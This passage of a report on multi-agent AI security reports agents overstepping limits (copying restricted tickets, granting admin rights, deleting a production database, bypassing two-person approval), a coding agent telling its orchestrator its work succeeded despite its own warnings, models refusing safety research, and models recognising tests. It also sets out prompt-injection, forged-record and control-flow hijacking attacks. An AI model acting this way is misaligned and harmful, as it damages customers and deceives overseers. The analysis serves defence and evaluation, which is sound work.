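A similar problem turned up in Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's software for managing IT requests and other business processes. These agents could find and recruit one another when they couldn't finish a task alone. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software, found that agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team and became discoverable by default, often without the customer realising it (The Hacker News, November 2025).

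Costello created a user who could open support tickets but couldn't read other people's. This user hid instructions in a ticket. When an administrator later asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent read the instructions and recruited a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read them. In other tests, the agents gave a user administrator rights and sent data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

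ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" and blamed the default settings. He advised customers to put agents with different duties on separate teams and to have a person approve powerful actions. AppOmni used the article to promote its own monitoring product, but ServiceNow's response supports its technical account.

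The fix that worked in the experiment by Ma and colleagues would not have stopped this attack, just as Copilot's restriction to the employee's permissions did not stop EchoLeak. By default, Now Assist agents already worked with the permissions of the person who started the task, in this case an administrator who could read both tickets. Nothing limited those permissions to what the task needed. Categorising one ticket doesn't require reading another or copying its contents anywhere.

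### Experiments on multi-agent systems

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that a group of agents can carry out an attack even though the same models resist other forms of it. They used three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, in five arrangements, because AutoGen offered three ways of coordinating the agents. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models.

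A user asked the system to open a file or web page that contained a fake error message, which claimed that a file had to be run as a program before it could be read. The agent that opened the file or page reported the error to the orchestrator. The orchestrator treated the report as an ordinary technical obstacle and told a third agent to run the file, which would have given an outsider control of the computer. The researchers call this control-flow hijacking because the attacker changes which agent acts next.

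In the main test, which began with a malicious web page, the researchers ran each pairing of model and arrangement 60 times, varying the error message and the wording of the user's request. The paper reports average attack success rates from 45% to 64% for the five arrangements, but simple averages of its figures for each model are higher, from 49% to 77%. With GPT-4o-mini and AutoGen's fixed-order arrangement, the attack succeeded every time. Ordinary prompt injection, which the researchers tested on four of the arrangements, succeeded in at most 1% of runs.

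A refusal by one agent did not always stop the group. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and another agent then ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and wrote a warning in the code, but told the orchestrator that its work had succeeded.

These models are now old, so the attack success rates measured on them are weak evidence about current products. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a lower rate on a six-agent system, where attacks that spread through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time. The difference could come from the setup as much as from the models.

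Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested newer models in two commercial products. They planted false records in a folder of documents, rather than malicious code, so their study is not a replication. They then asked the agent a factual question about the folder's contents. Each forgery had two clues that a careful reader could spot. It was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker sub-agent was GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows for how many of 180 questions the system gave the attacker's false answer.

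| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker sub-agent reads them | Equally strong sub-agent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, note by a "senior archivist" | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several kinds of forgery combined | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, note by a "senior archivist" | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, notice of a correction | 31 | 128 | not tested |
| Codex, notice of a correction | 172 | 180 | not tested |

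In the top three rows, the damage came from the weaker reader, not from delegation itself. With the combined forgeries, Opus 5 mentioned the missing reference line every time it read the files itself. Haiku mentioned it in its reports to Opus in only 96 of 180 runs, so in the other 84 Opus had to decide without knowing the line was missing.

The paper's title overstates the result. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost always fooled by the notice of correction when it read the files itself, and Opus 5 was fooled in 175 of 180 runs once the researchers removed both clues. A strong orchestrator is therefore not enough to make the system safe, and most of the risk a weaker sub-agent adds comes when the stronger model would have caught the forgery. The researchers also made the orchestrator delegate, by removing its file tools in Claude Code and instructing it to delegate in Codex. In normal use, it might have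 opened the file to check. When they told the orchestrator to read the record itself, it made no errors in 40 runs. Warning it that the files might be unreliable reduced errors from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40.

Explicit instructions hidden in the files failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. This is an improvement in the models, but it protects the retailer only against attackers who write their requests as commands. A shopper could instead forge a note from a manager approving a large refund. If a cheaper sub-agent summarises the correspondence, the support agent may see only that a manager approved the refund.

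### The proposals in *Intelligent AI Delegation*

Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for long delegation chains, including those that cross company boundaries. The first rule, attenuation, is that an agent handing on part of a task should pass on access only to the resources that part requires. For risky work, the access should also expire when the task ends and may need a person's approval.

A meta-permission limits what an agent may grant to others, separately from what it may do itself. An agent may be competent to use a permission but a poor judge of which other agents should have it. A retailer could allow its support agent to request refunds but forbid it to let any other agent do so. If the support agent started a sub-agent to translate a French shopper's email, the sub-agent could read that email but could not request a refund. An agent without the right to grant a permission could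 ask an outside verifier to approve the grant.

Other proposals deal with responsibility. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work, sends A a signed report, and is liable to A for the whole result. At certain points, which the paper calls liability firebreaks, an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the start for new authority. If an agent's behaviour becomes suspicious, the system should cancel its permissions and those of every agent that received authority through it.

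The paper reports no experiments, and some of its proposals depend on markets, reputation scores and automated contracts that most customers don't have. A signed report from B proves only that B signed it. In a simulation by Wang and Mannby, an agent that saw only a deceived worker's report repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 trials, and a signature on that report would not have prevented this. When the researchers also supplied the original record, the agent made no errors.

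Tomašev and colleagues also found that MCP has no policy layer for deep delegation chains, and that A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, accepts a task marked as complete without further verification. Their claim that MCP gives callers all-or-nothing access is too strong for servers that use OAuth scopes, but a scope still doesn't identify the person whose request the agent is carrying out or show how many agents have handled it.

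### Does splitting work among narrow agents reduce risk?

Delegation should arguably make agents safer. One agent with access to everything is an obvious target, so a customer could instead use several agents, each with only the permissions its job requires. An attacker who takes over one agent would then not gain the others' permissions.

An agent's reach includes everything it can get other agents to do, so an attacker who controls one agent can also act through any others that accept its requests. If a support agent can ask the billing agent for any payment and a records agent for any file, its reach is the combined reach of all three, even if its own permissions look narrow. Attenuation prevents this by limiting the request at each handover to what the caller was allowed to ask for.

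Securing each agent separately is not always enough to protect a group of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested a group in which each agent used CaMeL, a defence in which the model writes its plan as a short program before it reads untrusted data. One attack left the plans of the orchestrator and the database agent unchanged, but the notification agent's plan gained a step that emailed data to the attacker. This probably happened because text from the database reached the notification agent as part of its task, so the agent treated it as trusted when it wrote its plan. The individual defences still blocked some other attacks.

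Agents with narrow permissions can also exceed a shared limit together while each stays within its own. In another simulated workflow by Ma and colleagues, five service agents could each compensate the same customer up to a local limit, and the company capped the total. The combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. The agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often when the researchers put them under more pressure to perform. Attenuation doesn't solve this, because every payment was within the individual agent's limit. The company needs one running total that the payment software checks before each payment.

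Narrow access can also leave an agent without the information it needs to notice a problem. In 149 of 240 runs of a contract-review workflow from the same study, agents sent the work to a reviewer who lacked access to the relevant policy, and they found the decisive flaw in the contract less often as a result. Similarly, a billing agent that cannot read shoppers' emails is protected from hidden instructions in them, but it cannot see that the shopper asked for only $60.

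Attenuation has limits even when the software enforces it perfectly. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if a system checks permissions but not the content or quantity of data, it cannot prevent leaks through a destination that the agent is allowed to use and an outsider can observe. The retailer's email replies are such a destination. In a 90-run test, the researchers' system reduced the leak rate from 84% to 20% and still completed every task.

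Splitting the work is most useful when it keeps an attacker's text away from the agent with the power to act. The retailer could have one agent read shoppers' emails without access to customer records or payments. This agent would fill in a form with an order number and one of a few fixed reasons, such as "arrived broken". Software would check that the order belongs to the shopper, look up its price, and pass the request to the billing agent with the $200 limit attached. A hidden instruction could still make the first agent choose the wrong reason, but it could not make the agent request $10,000, because the form has no field for an amount. If the first agent wrote a free-text summary instead, the summary could pass the hidden instruction to the billing agent, and using two agents would be about as risky as using one.

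## How an approved agent's access changes over time

After a customer approves an agent, its configuration changes as employees add connectors and move to new jobs, toolmakers edit their software, and developers retire old models. These changes can cause authority drift, which is change over time in what a deployed agent is able or permitted to do. Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *AgentRiskBOM* that authority drift can happen even when the model, the application code and the list of software components stay the same, for example when someone adds a tool with write access or removes an approval step.

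*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar term, "authorization drift", for an agent that oversteps its permission during a task through steps that each look reasonable, such as moving from a dataset it may read to a related one it may not. In authority drift, the permission itself changes, and the agent may behave exactly as before.

### Sources of drift

The table gives the typical case for each source.

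| Source | What changes | Who decides | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors kept after a job ends | The agent can still use a system it no longer needs | The employee who connected it | Often only that employee |
| Roles inherited from an account | The agent gains whatever access the account gains | Whoever manages staff access | The account's owner, but not necessarily anyone responsible for the agent |
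| Tools and other third-party components | What a tool does, or what the model reads about it | The tool's maker | Often nobody at the customer |
| Model upgrades | How the agent uses the same permissions | The developer and the vendor | The customer, through a notice |
| Stored memory | The data the agent can draw on, and how it tends to act | The vendor or customer turns memory on, and daily use fills it | Usually nobody |
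| Authorisation cached at start-up | The customer withdraws access, but the agent keeps it | Whoever built the permission check | Nobody, unless someone tests it |

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In 44 of them, a permission or decision that a user had delegated for one purpose extended to other purposes. The paper defines agents broadly enough to include chatbots, but 28 of the 44 cases involved systems that took the lead in a task. The databases contain only incidents that became public, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs.

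An old permission may also allow more than its purpose suggests. In another case in the collection, a Cursor coding agent was doing routine work in a test environment at a company called PocketOS. It used a token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed deletions in the live system. The agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

Software tests can miss a leftover credential. In an invented example from *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), a company switches from workspace-wide tokens to permissions limited to each task. Several releases later, a coding agent working from an outdated copy of the code adds a connector that uses one of the old tokens. The tests pass because their simulated permission system authorises every tool.

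An agent that inherits a person's access can bypass controls that require human approval. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it took on a bug in December 2025. Amazon Web Services normally requires two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro's inherited access let it bypass this rule. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

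Kiro had this access from the start of its task, but an agent can also gain access gradually. Suppose the retailer's support agent runs under the head of support's login. If the company promotes her and gives her access to payroll records, the agent can open them too. The IT department approved that access for her, and nobody considered whether the agent should have it.

### Tools that change after approval

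In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in MCP's public registry. Of these, 51% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 41%, at least one change left every identifier the same, though many of these changes were only reworded descriptions. More seriously, 370 servers had moved to a different host, and MCP does not notify customers who have already installed them. Kraishan believes most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the customer's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

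The 51% figure leaves out servers with only one version, which makes the registry look less stable than it is. Across all 21,643 servers, the share is 21%. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that about 12% of entries changed within 30 days, while the short description changed in only 3% of cases. Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found no obvious hidden instructions in their tool descriptions, so most of this drift is probably ordinary maintenance.

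But the registry doesn't record the tool descriptions that the model reads. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, examined the code of 515 servers and found that the latest version had modified or dropped 55% of the original tools. When they simulated such changes and gave agents the same tasks before and after, task performance fell by about 14% with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They didn't measure safety, but the drop shows that results from one version of a tool may not hold for the next.

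The same request can also have a different effect when a tool's version changes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares two versions of GitHub's MCP server. If a request to create a code repository doesn't specify who can see it, version 1.4.0 makes the repository private and version 1.3.0 makes it public. A customer that returns to the older version while a request is waiting for approval could publish code that the agent had correctly expected to stay private. Tool descriptions don't always reveal such differences. One version of DBHub, a database tool, let a request change data in read-only mode, while a later version with the same description rejected the request.

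Staying on a fixed version helps with software that the customer runs itself, but a remote service can change without a new version number. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. Seven tools gave different responses although every recorded version number was unchanged. At least one of the seven reported current conditions, which naturally vary, so not all of the differences are faults.

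### Model upgrades and stored memory

Customers usually hear about model upgrades, but they can't always refuse them. Microsoft retired GPT-4o for most agents in its Copilot Studio product in October 2025 and made GPT-4.1 the default. Customers could keep the old model for another 30 days by changing a setting. For the move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 in May 2026, customers had a month to test the new model and could delay the change once by 30 days, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, itelio's repost of Microsoft's notice.

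A newer model is not necessarily safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were too large to attribute to sampling noise, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40% to 63%, and GPT's rose by 15 percentage points. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that newer generations generally resist prompt injection better, though not reliably.

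A provider may change a model without renaming it. In a small manual trial reported in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change, but models often give different answers to the same request, so one failure is weak evidence of that.

Memory gives an agent more data to draw on and can alter its choices, even though the customer's list of permissions stays the same. Wang and colleagues found 56 incidents in which a system's behaviour drifted through repeated use. In one, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks while customers talked it into cutting prices to zero, giving away stock and buying a live fish, and the business went broke.

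Memory can also interact with other changes. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models a record of three harmful past steps and asked them to choose the next action in 100 scenarios. Four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never chose an unsafe action. The researchers then added one sentence that asked the model to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour, and the same four models chose unsafe actions in 91% to 98% of scenarios. A customer that tested the stored history without that sentence would have had no warning of the result. (Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro, often chose unsafe actions even without it.)

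An agent can keep returning stored data after permission to access the source has been withdrawn. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft Copilot kept returning cached content from GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Caching an authorisation decision can likewise let an agent keep access it should have lost. If the software checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, the agent could keep reading records in the retailer's customer database all week after the retailer withdrew access on Monday.

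### Two scenarios from the Five Eyes agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, all from countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, illustrate these risks with two hypothetical scenarios in their May 2026 guidance.

In one scenario, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and communicate with suppliers. It gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and assesses those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents begin to rely on the agent's output and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions appear under a trusted agent's identity.

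The procurement agent's own permissions need not have changed. They were too broad on the first day and became more dangerous as other agents began to trust the procurement agent. A reviewer who compared its current permissions with the approved ones might have found no difference.

In the second scenario, an agent sorts support tickets and uses internal tools to look up accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on cached authorisation decisions, the attacker can use it for account-management functions that should require a new check for each request. The agents are also poorly separated, so the attacker can then reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

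Both scenarios are plausible, but they aren't evidence of how often such attacks happen. The agencies recommend that organisations log changes to identities and privileges, audit them regularly for drift, and authorise each request as it arrives.

### Recording an agent's authority with AgentRiskBOM

To notice drift, a customer needs a record of what it approved. Software companies often keep a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. Dutta and Moharir observe that such a list might reveal that an agent includes a web-browser library, but not whether it can send an email without approval. Their AgentRiskBOM, published in June 2026, is a structured file for recording this kind of authority. Its fields include:

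- the agent's owner, purpose and model
- a hash of its instructions, which is a short code that changes whenever the text changes
- each tool's source, description, permissions and possible side effects
- the data and memory the agent can use, and the scope of its credentials
- how far it can act alone, and which actions need a person's approval
- its links to other agents
- the logs that would let someone reconstruct an incident.

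A program compares two versions of the file field by field and labels each difference, such as a new tool, a wider permission or a missing approval step. The customer can run it before each release and have someone review the risky changes.

Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. They made 33 changes to the records, and the program found and correctly labelled all of them. Because they made the changes in the same fields that the program compares, the result shows only that software can catch changes somebody has recorded. The program would miss a connector that nobody added to the record.

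Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools. Most agents would also be hard to investigate after an incident. On a 100-point scale for the quality of logs and other evidence, coding agents averaged 35 and agents built around document retrieval averaged 21. The overall risk scores are rough, since a second scoring formula ranked the agents in a similar order but gave them the same risk label only 46% of the time.

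### Six months of changes at the retailer

Suppose the retailer launches its support agent in January with four results in hand: the developer's figure of 1 in 100 for planted instructions, the vendor's mailbox test, the audit of the vendor, and the retailer's own check that the billing software rejects refunds above $200. Its change log for the next six months, which is invented, has three entries:

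- **March, model upgrade.** The vendor moves the product to the developer's next model and notifies the retailer. The developer publishes a new figure for planted instructions, 1 in 200, and the vendor repeats its mailbox test.
- **April, shared drive.** A kettle recall brings in questions about faulty parts, so a support manager connects a drive that holds supplier contracts and product notices. The recall ends after two weeks, but the drive stays connected.
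- **June, altered tool description.** The database company edits the description of its lookup tool. The old text told the model to search by email address, and the new text recommends searching by surname. The company tells nobody.

The table shows which results still apply after each entry. From April, the first two rows refer to the new results from March.

| Test result | After the March upgrade | After the shared drive | After the new description |
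|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test of planted instructions | The 1 in 100 result has lapsed | Still applies to the model, but the test did not cover this drive | Still applies to the model, but the test did not cover this tool |
| Vendor's mailbox test | The January result has lapsed | Still applies to ordinary emails, but has lapsed for what the agent could disclose | Has also lapsed for tasks that look up a customer |
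| Audit of the vendor | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies, but never covered the database company |
| Retailer's check of the $200 limit | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies |

The refund check remains valid because the billing software enforces the limit, and none of the three changes affects that software. The audit also remains valid, but it was never strong evidence about how the agent behaves.

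The drive is the agent's fourth source of private data, which raises the number of possible leak paths from six to eight. If suppliers can upload files to the drive, it also gives attackers another place to plant instructions.

The June edit could affect the agent's work immediately, even though it looks trivial. A search by email address usually returned one shopper's record, while a search for "Smith" might return fifty. The agent's credential always covered those records, but now the agent has other shoppers' details in its context when it writes a reply. The retailer could have tested the edit before it went live, but only if the retailer had known about it.

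### What ordinary access reviews catch

Companies might already deal with this through access reviews, in which managers periodically check accounts and permissions and remove those nobody needs. The Five Eyes agencies partly agree, since they advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks.

An access review works well for permissions that are listed. The retailer's next review should find the access to the shared drive, and a careful reviewer would question the procurement agent's broad access even if it had never changed. Inherited roles are harder to spot. If the support agent uses the head of support's login, the reviewer sees only the manager's account, with access that suits her job.

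Even a listed permission can cause problems between reviews. If the retailer reviews permissions every three months, the drive could stay connected for most of that time after the recall ends. The reviewer may also misjudge a permission from its name, as the domain-management token at PocketOS shows. And if the agent relies on a cached decision, removing the permission may have no effect until the agent restarts.

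Access reviews don't cover changes that don't alter an agent's permissions, such as the model upgrade, new memories and the June edit. To catch changes to the text of registry entries, Bharti tested re-checking only the servers that had changed most often. Re-checking 5% of servers this way caught only about 20% of the previously observed servers whose descriptions later changed. Few servers had any history of such changes, and the method could not rank new servers.

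Bharti instead recommends re-checking a description whenever its hash changes, along with periodic checks of the whole registry. The retailer could use the same method on the tool descriptions its agent reads. This would have caught the June edit, but not the change in DBHub, where the description stayed the same. To find that kind of change, the retailer would have to call the tool and check what it does.

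## What pre-deployment evaluation measures and what it leaves out

A model upgrade, a shared drive and an edited tool description each outdated some of the retailer's test results. Those results did not fully cover the retailer's setup even on the first day, because developers, vendors and researchers test agents in mock workplaces they build themselves.

### How an agent evaluation works

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AgentS4D*, tested agents that do office work on a computer. Their method is fairly typical:

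1. They took 76 office tasks from an existing collection. Each task came with a folder of files and asked for a finished document, such as a manual.
2. They built a simulated workplace. Every run started in a fresh container, an isolated environment with no trace of earlier runs. Stand-ins replaced the email and messaging services, and all the passwords were fake.
3. They planted a hostile instruction in one place, such as an uploaded file, a web page or a tool's description. This produced 328 cases. The imaginary attacker knew the task but had to write the instruction in advance and could not change it after seeing how the agent reacted.
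4. They decided before each run what evidence would count as unsafe, such as a deleted file or a message in the simulated mail service. A program that the agent could not see looked for this evidence afterwards.
5. They combined four harnesses with five models and ran each of the 20 combinations once on every case, for 6,560 runs.
6. They scored each run twice, once for whether the agent finished the task and once for whether it did anything unsafe.

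The agents did something unsafe in 4,461 runs (68%). In 97% of those runs they also finished the task, so a vendor that checked only the finished document would have missed nearly all of the unsafe behaviour.

The score depends heavily on the definition of failure. Suppose the support agent tries to email ten customer records to a stranger and the mail server rejects the message. Zhou and colleagues would count this run as unsafe because the agent made the attempt. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) would not, because it counts an attack only if it achieves its intended effect. An agent can also pass because it never opened the file that contained the malicious instruction. Zhou and colleagues separate these runs from those in which the agent definitely read the instruction and did nothing harmful.

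Researchers also choose cases in which something is likely to go wrong. For *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) collected 175,891 skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) from two public marketplaces and selected 263 risky ones to test. Even the safest combinations of model and harness acted unsafely in about 17% of these cases, but the rate for a skill picked at random is presumably much lower. Kuang and colleagues kept a case only if the attack succeeded in at least two of three trial runs on one setup, so their attacks may work best on models similar to the one used in those trials.

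These rates are useful for comparing agents that face the same attacks, but a customer can't use them directly as the probabilities in the expected-harm formula, because the customer's agent will face a different mix of requests.

### The customer's configuration

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. The agent gets its tools and permissions at deployment, after the developer has trained the model. They observe that a failure often appears at a later stage than its cause. For example, a support agent might leak a supplier's contract in June because of a connector added in April.

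A vendor can't test every configuration in advance. Suppose its product has 20 optional connectors, and the customer can set each one to off, read-only or read-write. The number of possible configurations is

**3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401**

or about 3.5 billion. A vendor that tested one configuration per second would need about 110 years. The count also leaves out the choice of model, the customer's instructions and the folders that each connector can open.

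The vendor doesn't need to test them all, however, because many failures depend on only two or three connectors, such as one that reads private data and one that sends messages. Twenty connectors form 190 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of settings, for a total of 1,710. Each configuration tests one combination for every pair, so a few dozen well-chosen configurations can cover all 1,710.

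A bigger obstacle is that the vendor doesn't know how the retailer uses and sets up the systems the agent connects to. The vendor can test read-write access to a customer database, but it doesn't know that the retailer's staff write private notes about shoppers in the address field, or that the retailer's billing agent pays whatever the support agent requests.

### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose the vendor runs the support agent on 300 test tickets and sees no failures. If the agent fails on a share *p* of tickets, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual way to find an upper bound is to ask which failure rate would make this result only 5% likely:

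**(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01**

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs). If the retailer grows to 2,000 tickets a day, the test cannot rule out 20 failures a day, though the true rate may be much lower. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the vendor would need about 6,000 clean runs. To bring it down to one a year, the vendor would need about 2.2 million.

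The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that live tickets resemble the test tickets. If the vendor wrote 30 tickets and ran each one ten times, it tested only 30 situations. The agent's failures may depend mostly on the wording of the ticket, and the upper bound would then be closer to 10% than to 1%.

The contents of the test tickets also matter. If all 300 were hostile emails, the 1% failure rate applies only to hostile emails. If one email in 1,000 were hostile, the retailer would receive two hostile emails a day, and one attack would succeed every 50 days on average. But the test would provide no evidence about mistakes on ordinary tickets, which are far more common.

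More runs lower the upper bound but don't make the test more realistic. Even ten thousand runs in a demonstration mailbox don't show how the agent would behave in the retailer's shared drive.

### Simulated services

Testers use simulated services because an agent can do real damage during a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran cybersecurity tests with live internet access. According to OpenAI, AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. Across 122 attempts, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical paper, as quoted by Willison. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations, though AISI knew of no resulting harm.

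Simulation avoids this danger but makes the test less accurate. In *OpenSkillRisk*, the mock services always give the same reply to the same request, whereas real services time out, change without notice and contain other people's mistakes. Better simulations take a lot of work to build. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Building the copies and the test cases took 17 specialists 20 months, and the copies reproduce only each service's core functions.

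A faulty simulation can also make an agent look safer than it is. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated an asset manager's client database to see whether an agent would email people it shouldn't. In the pilot version, every search returned the same 50 records first, those of the clients the agent was most clearly allowed to contact. However far the agent widened its search, it never saw anyone off limits, so the test recorded no harm. Voroshilov found this fault only by looking for ways the simulation might prevent the agent from causing harm. This and three other faults made 51 runs unusable.

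Other shortcuts make agents look more dangerous. Kuang and colleagues switched off the harnesses' approval prompts and the sandbox built into OpenAI's Codex so the runs could proceed unattended. A customer whose staff review risky actions might stop some of the attacks that succeeded in this test.

### Memory, recovery and other unmeasured properties

In *Clawed and Dangerous* (March 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on agent security. They checked the ten benchmarks among them against eight measures that they considered important for a platform in everyday use. Six of the eight measures were missing from all ten benchmarks.

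| Measure | What a benchmark would check | Benchmarks that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability overreach | Whether the agent uses tools beyond its declared permissions | 0 of 10 |
| Time to recovery | How long the platform takes to recover from an attack | 0 of 10 |
| Provenance | Whether records show where each action and stored memory came from | 0 of 10 |
| Changes of plan | Whether the agent needs new authorisation when its plan changes | 0 of 10 |
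| Breadth of audit | Whether the logs contain what an investigator would need | 0 of 10 |
| Revocation | How quickly withdrawing a permission contains the damage | 0 of 10 |
| Memory across sessions | Whether harmful stored text affects later sessions | 1 of 10, in part |
| Efficiency under safeguards | How well the agent does ordinary work with strong controls on | 3 of 10, in part |

Several of these measures matter most after an attack has succeeded. If the retailer's agent leaks a customer record, the retailer will want to know whether it leaked any others and whether withdrawing its credential will stop it at once, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

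The review's assessment of the benchmarks is a little harsh. The eight measures are the review's own, and a single analyst did the coding without a second person to check it. Some of the measures aren't practical yet. For example, a benchmark can't measure whether an agent exceeds its declared permissions until there is a standard way to declare them. Newer benchmarks are also broader. *EvoRiskBench* includes attacks that arrive through the agent's memory, its sub-agents and other agents, but it scores only the attack, the user's task and the severity of the harm, not recovery or revocation.

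All ten benchmarks in the review test the agent in a single session. One of them, ASB, plants false memories, but it records only whether the attack succeeds and doesn't track the memory in later sessions. *AgentS4D* fills the agent's memory before some runs and discards it afterwards. These tests can show how an agent reacts to a bad memory, but not how bad memories build up in daily use. A test that started in a fresh container each time would probably have missed the failure of the vending agent, which developed over three weeks as customers talked it into giving away stock.

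### Attackers who adapt

The attacker in *AgentS4D* writes one instruction and never sees the result. A real attacker could email the retailer, read the reply, and try a different wording.

DTap automates this process with an attacking agent. The agent chooses from more than 200 strategies, decides where to place its instructions, checks in the simulated service whether the attack worked, and tries again if it didn't. Human reviewers then checked the resulting attacks. In one, a forged email thread makes it look as though the user has already approved releasing confidential data. Another splits a theft across several harmless-looking notes: a request to update the user's emergency contact, a request to send a deposit to the emergency contact, and a calendar entry with an instruction to work through the to-do list.

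Even the most robust agent, Claude Code, had an attack success rate of over 25%. This may understate what a determined attacker could do, because the researchers developed the attacks against a stand-in agent before trying them on the other agents. Someone who wants to steal from the retailer can practise on the retailer's own agent, although they will see only its replies.

The fixed attacks in *AgentS4D* had a higher success rate, but its tasks, models and definition of failure were different. To measure how much adaptation raises the success rate, researchers would have to run fixed and adaptive attacks on the same agent.

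### Models that recognise a test

Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Simulated workplaces contain many clues. For example, every email address in Voroshilov's client database ended in ".invalid", which no working address does, and the accounts and credentials in *OpenSkillRisk* were fictional placeholders.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on tests of a model released in September. It describes "verbalized metagaming", in which the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do, includes reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advised readers to consider the test results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.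 The chain of thought contains only the reasoning that the model writes down, so a model could recognise a test without leaving any evidence there.

The 1% upper bound on the failure rate from 300 clean runs can be too low if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about 30 of the 300 runs then provide information about its behaviour in deployment, and the upper bound rises to about 10%. The tester can't correct for this without knowing how often the model recognised the test.

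Testers can try to make the scenarios more convincing. AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. According to a summary on the website Nexairi, the models could not reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use, and AISI found no confirmed sabotage. But two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, frequently refused to do the research, and a refusal provides little evidence of how a model would behave if it did the work.

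A model can also mistake a real system for a test. After the July runs on the live internet, AISI was unsure how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### Does the model matter more than the deployment?

Two 2026 studies appear to disagree about whether the model or its deployment matters more. *EvoRiskBench*, from October, found that attack success varied more between models than between harnesses. *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, from September, is subtitled "Deployment Practice, Not Model Capability, Determines Agentic Compliance".

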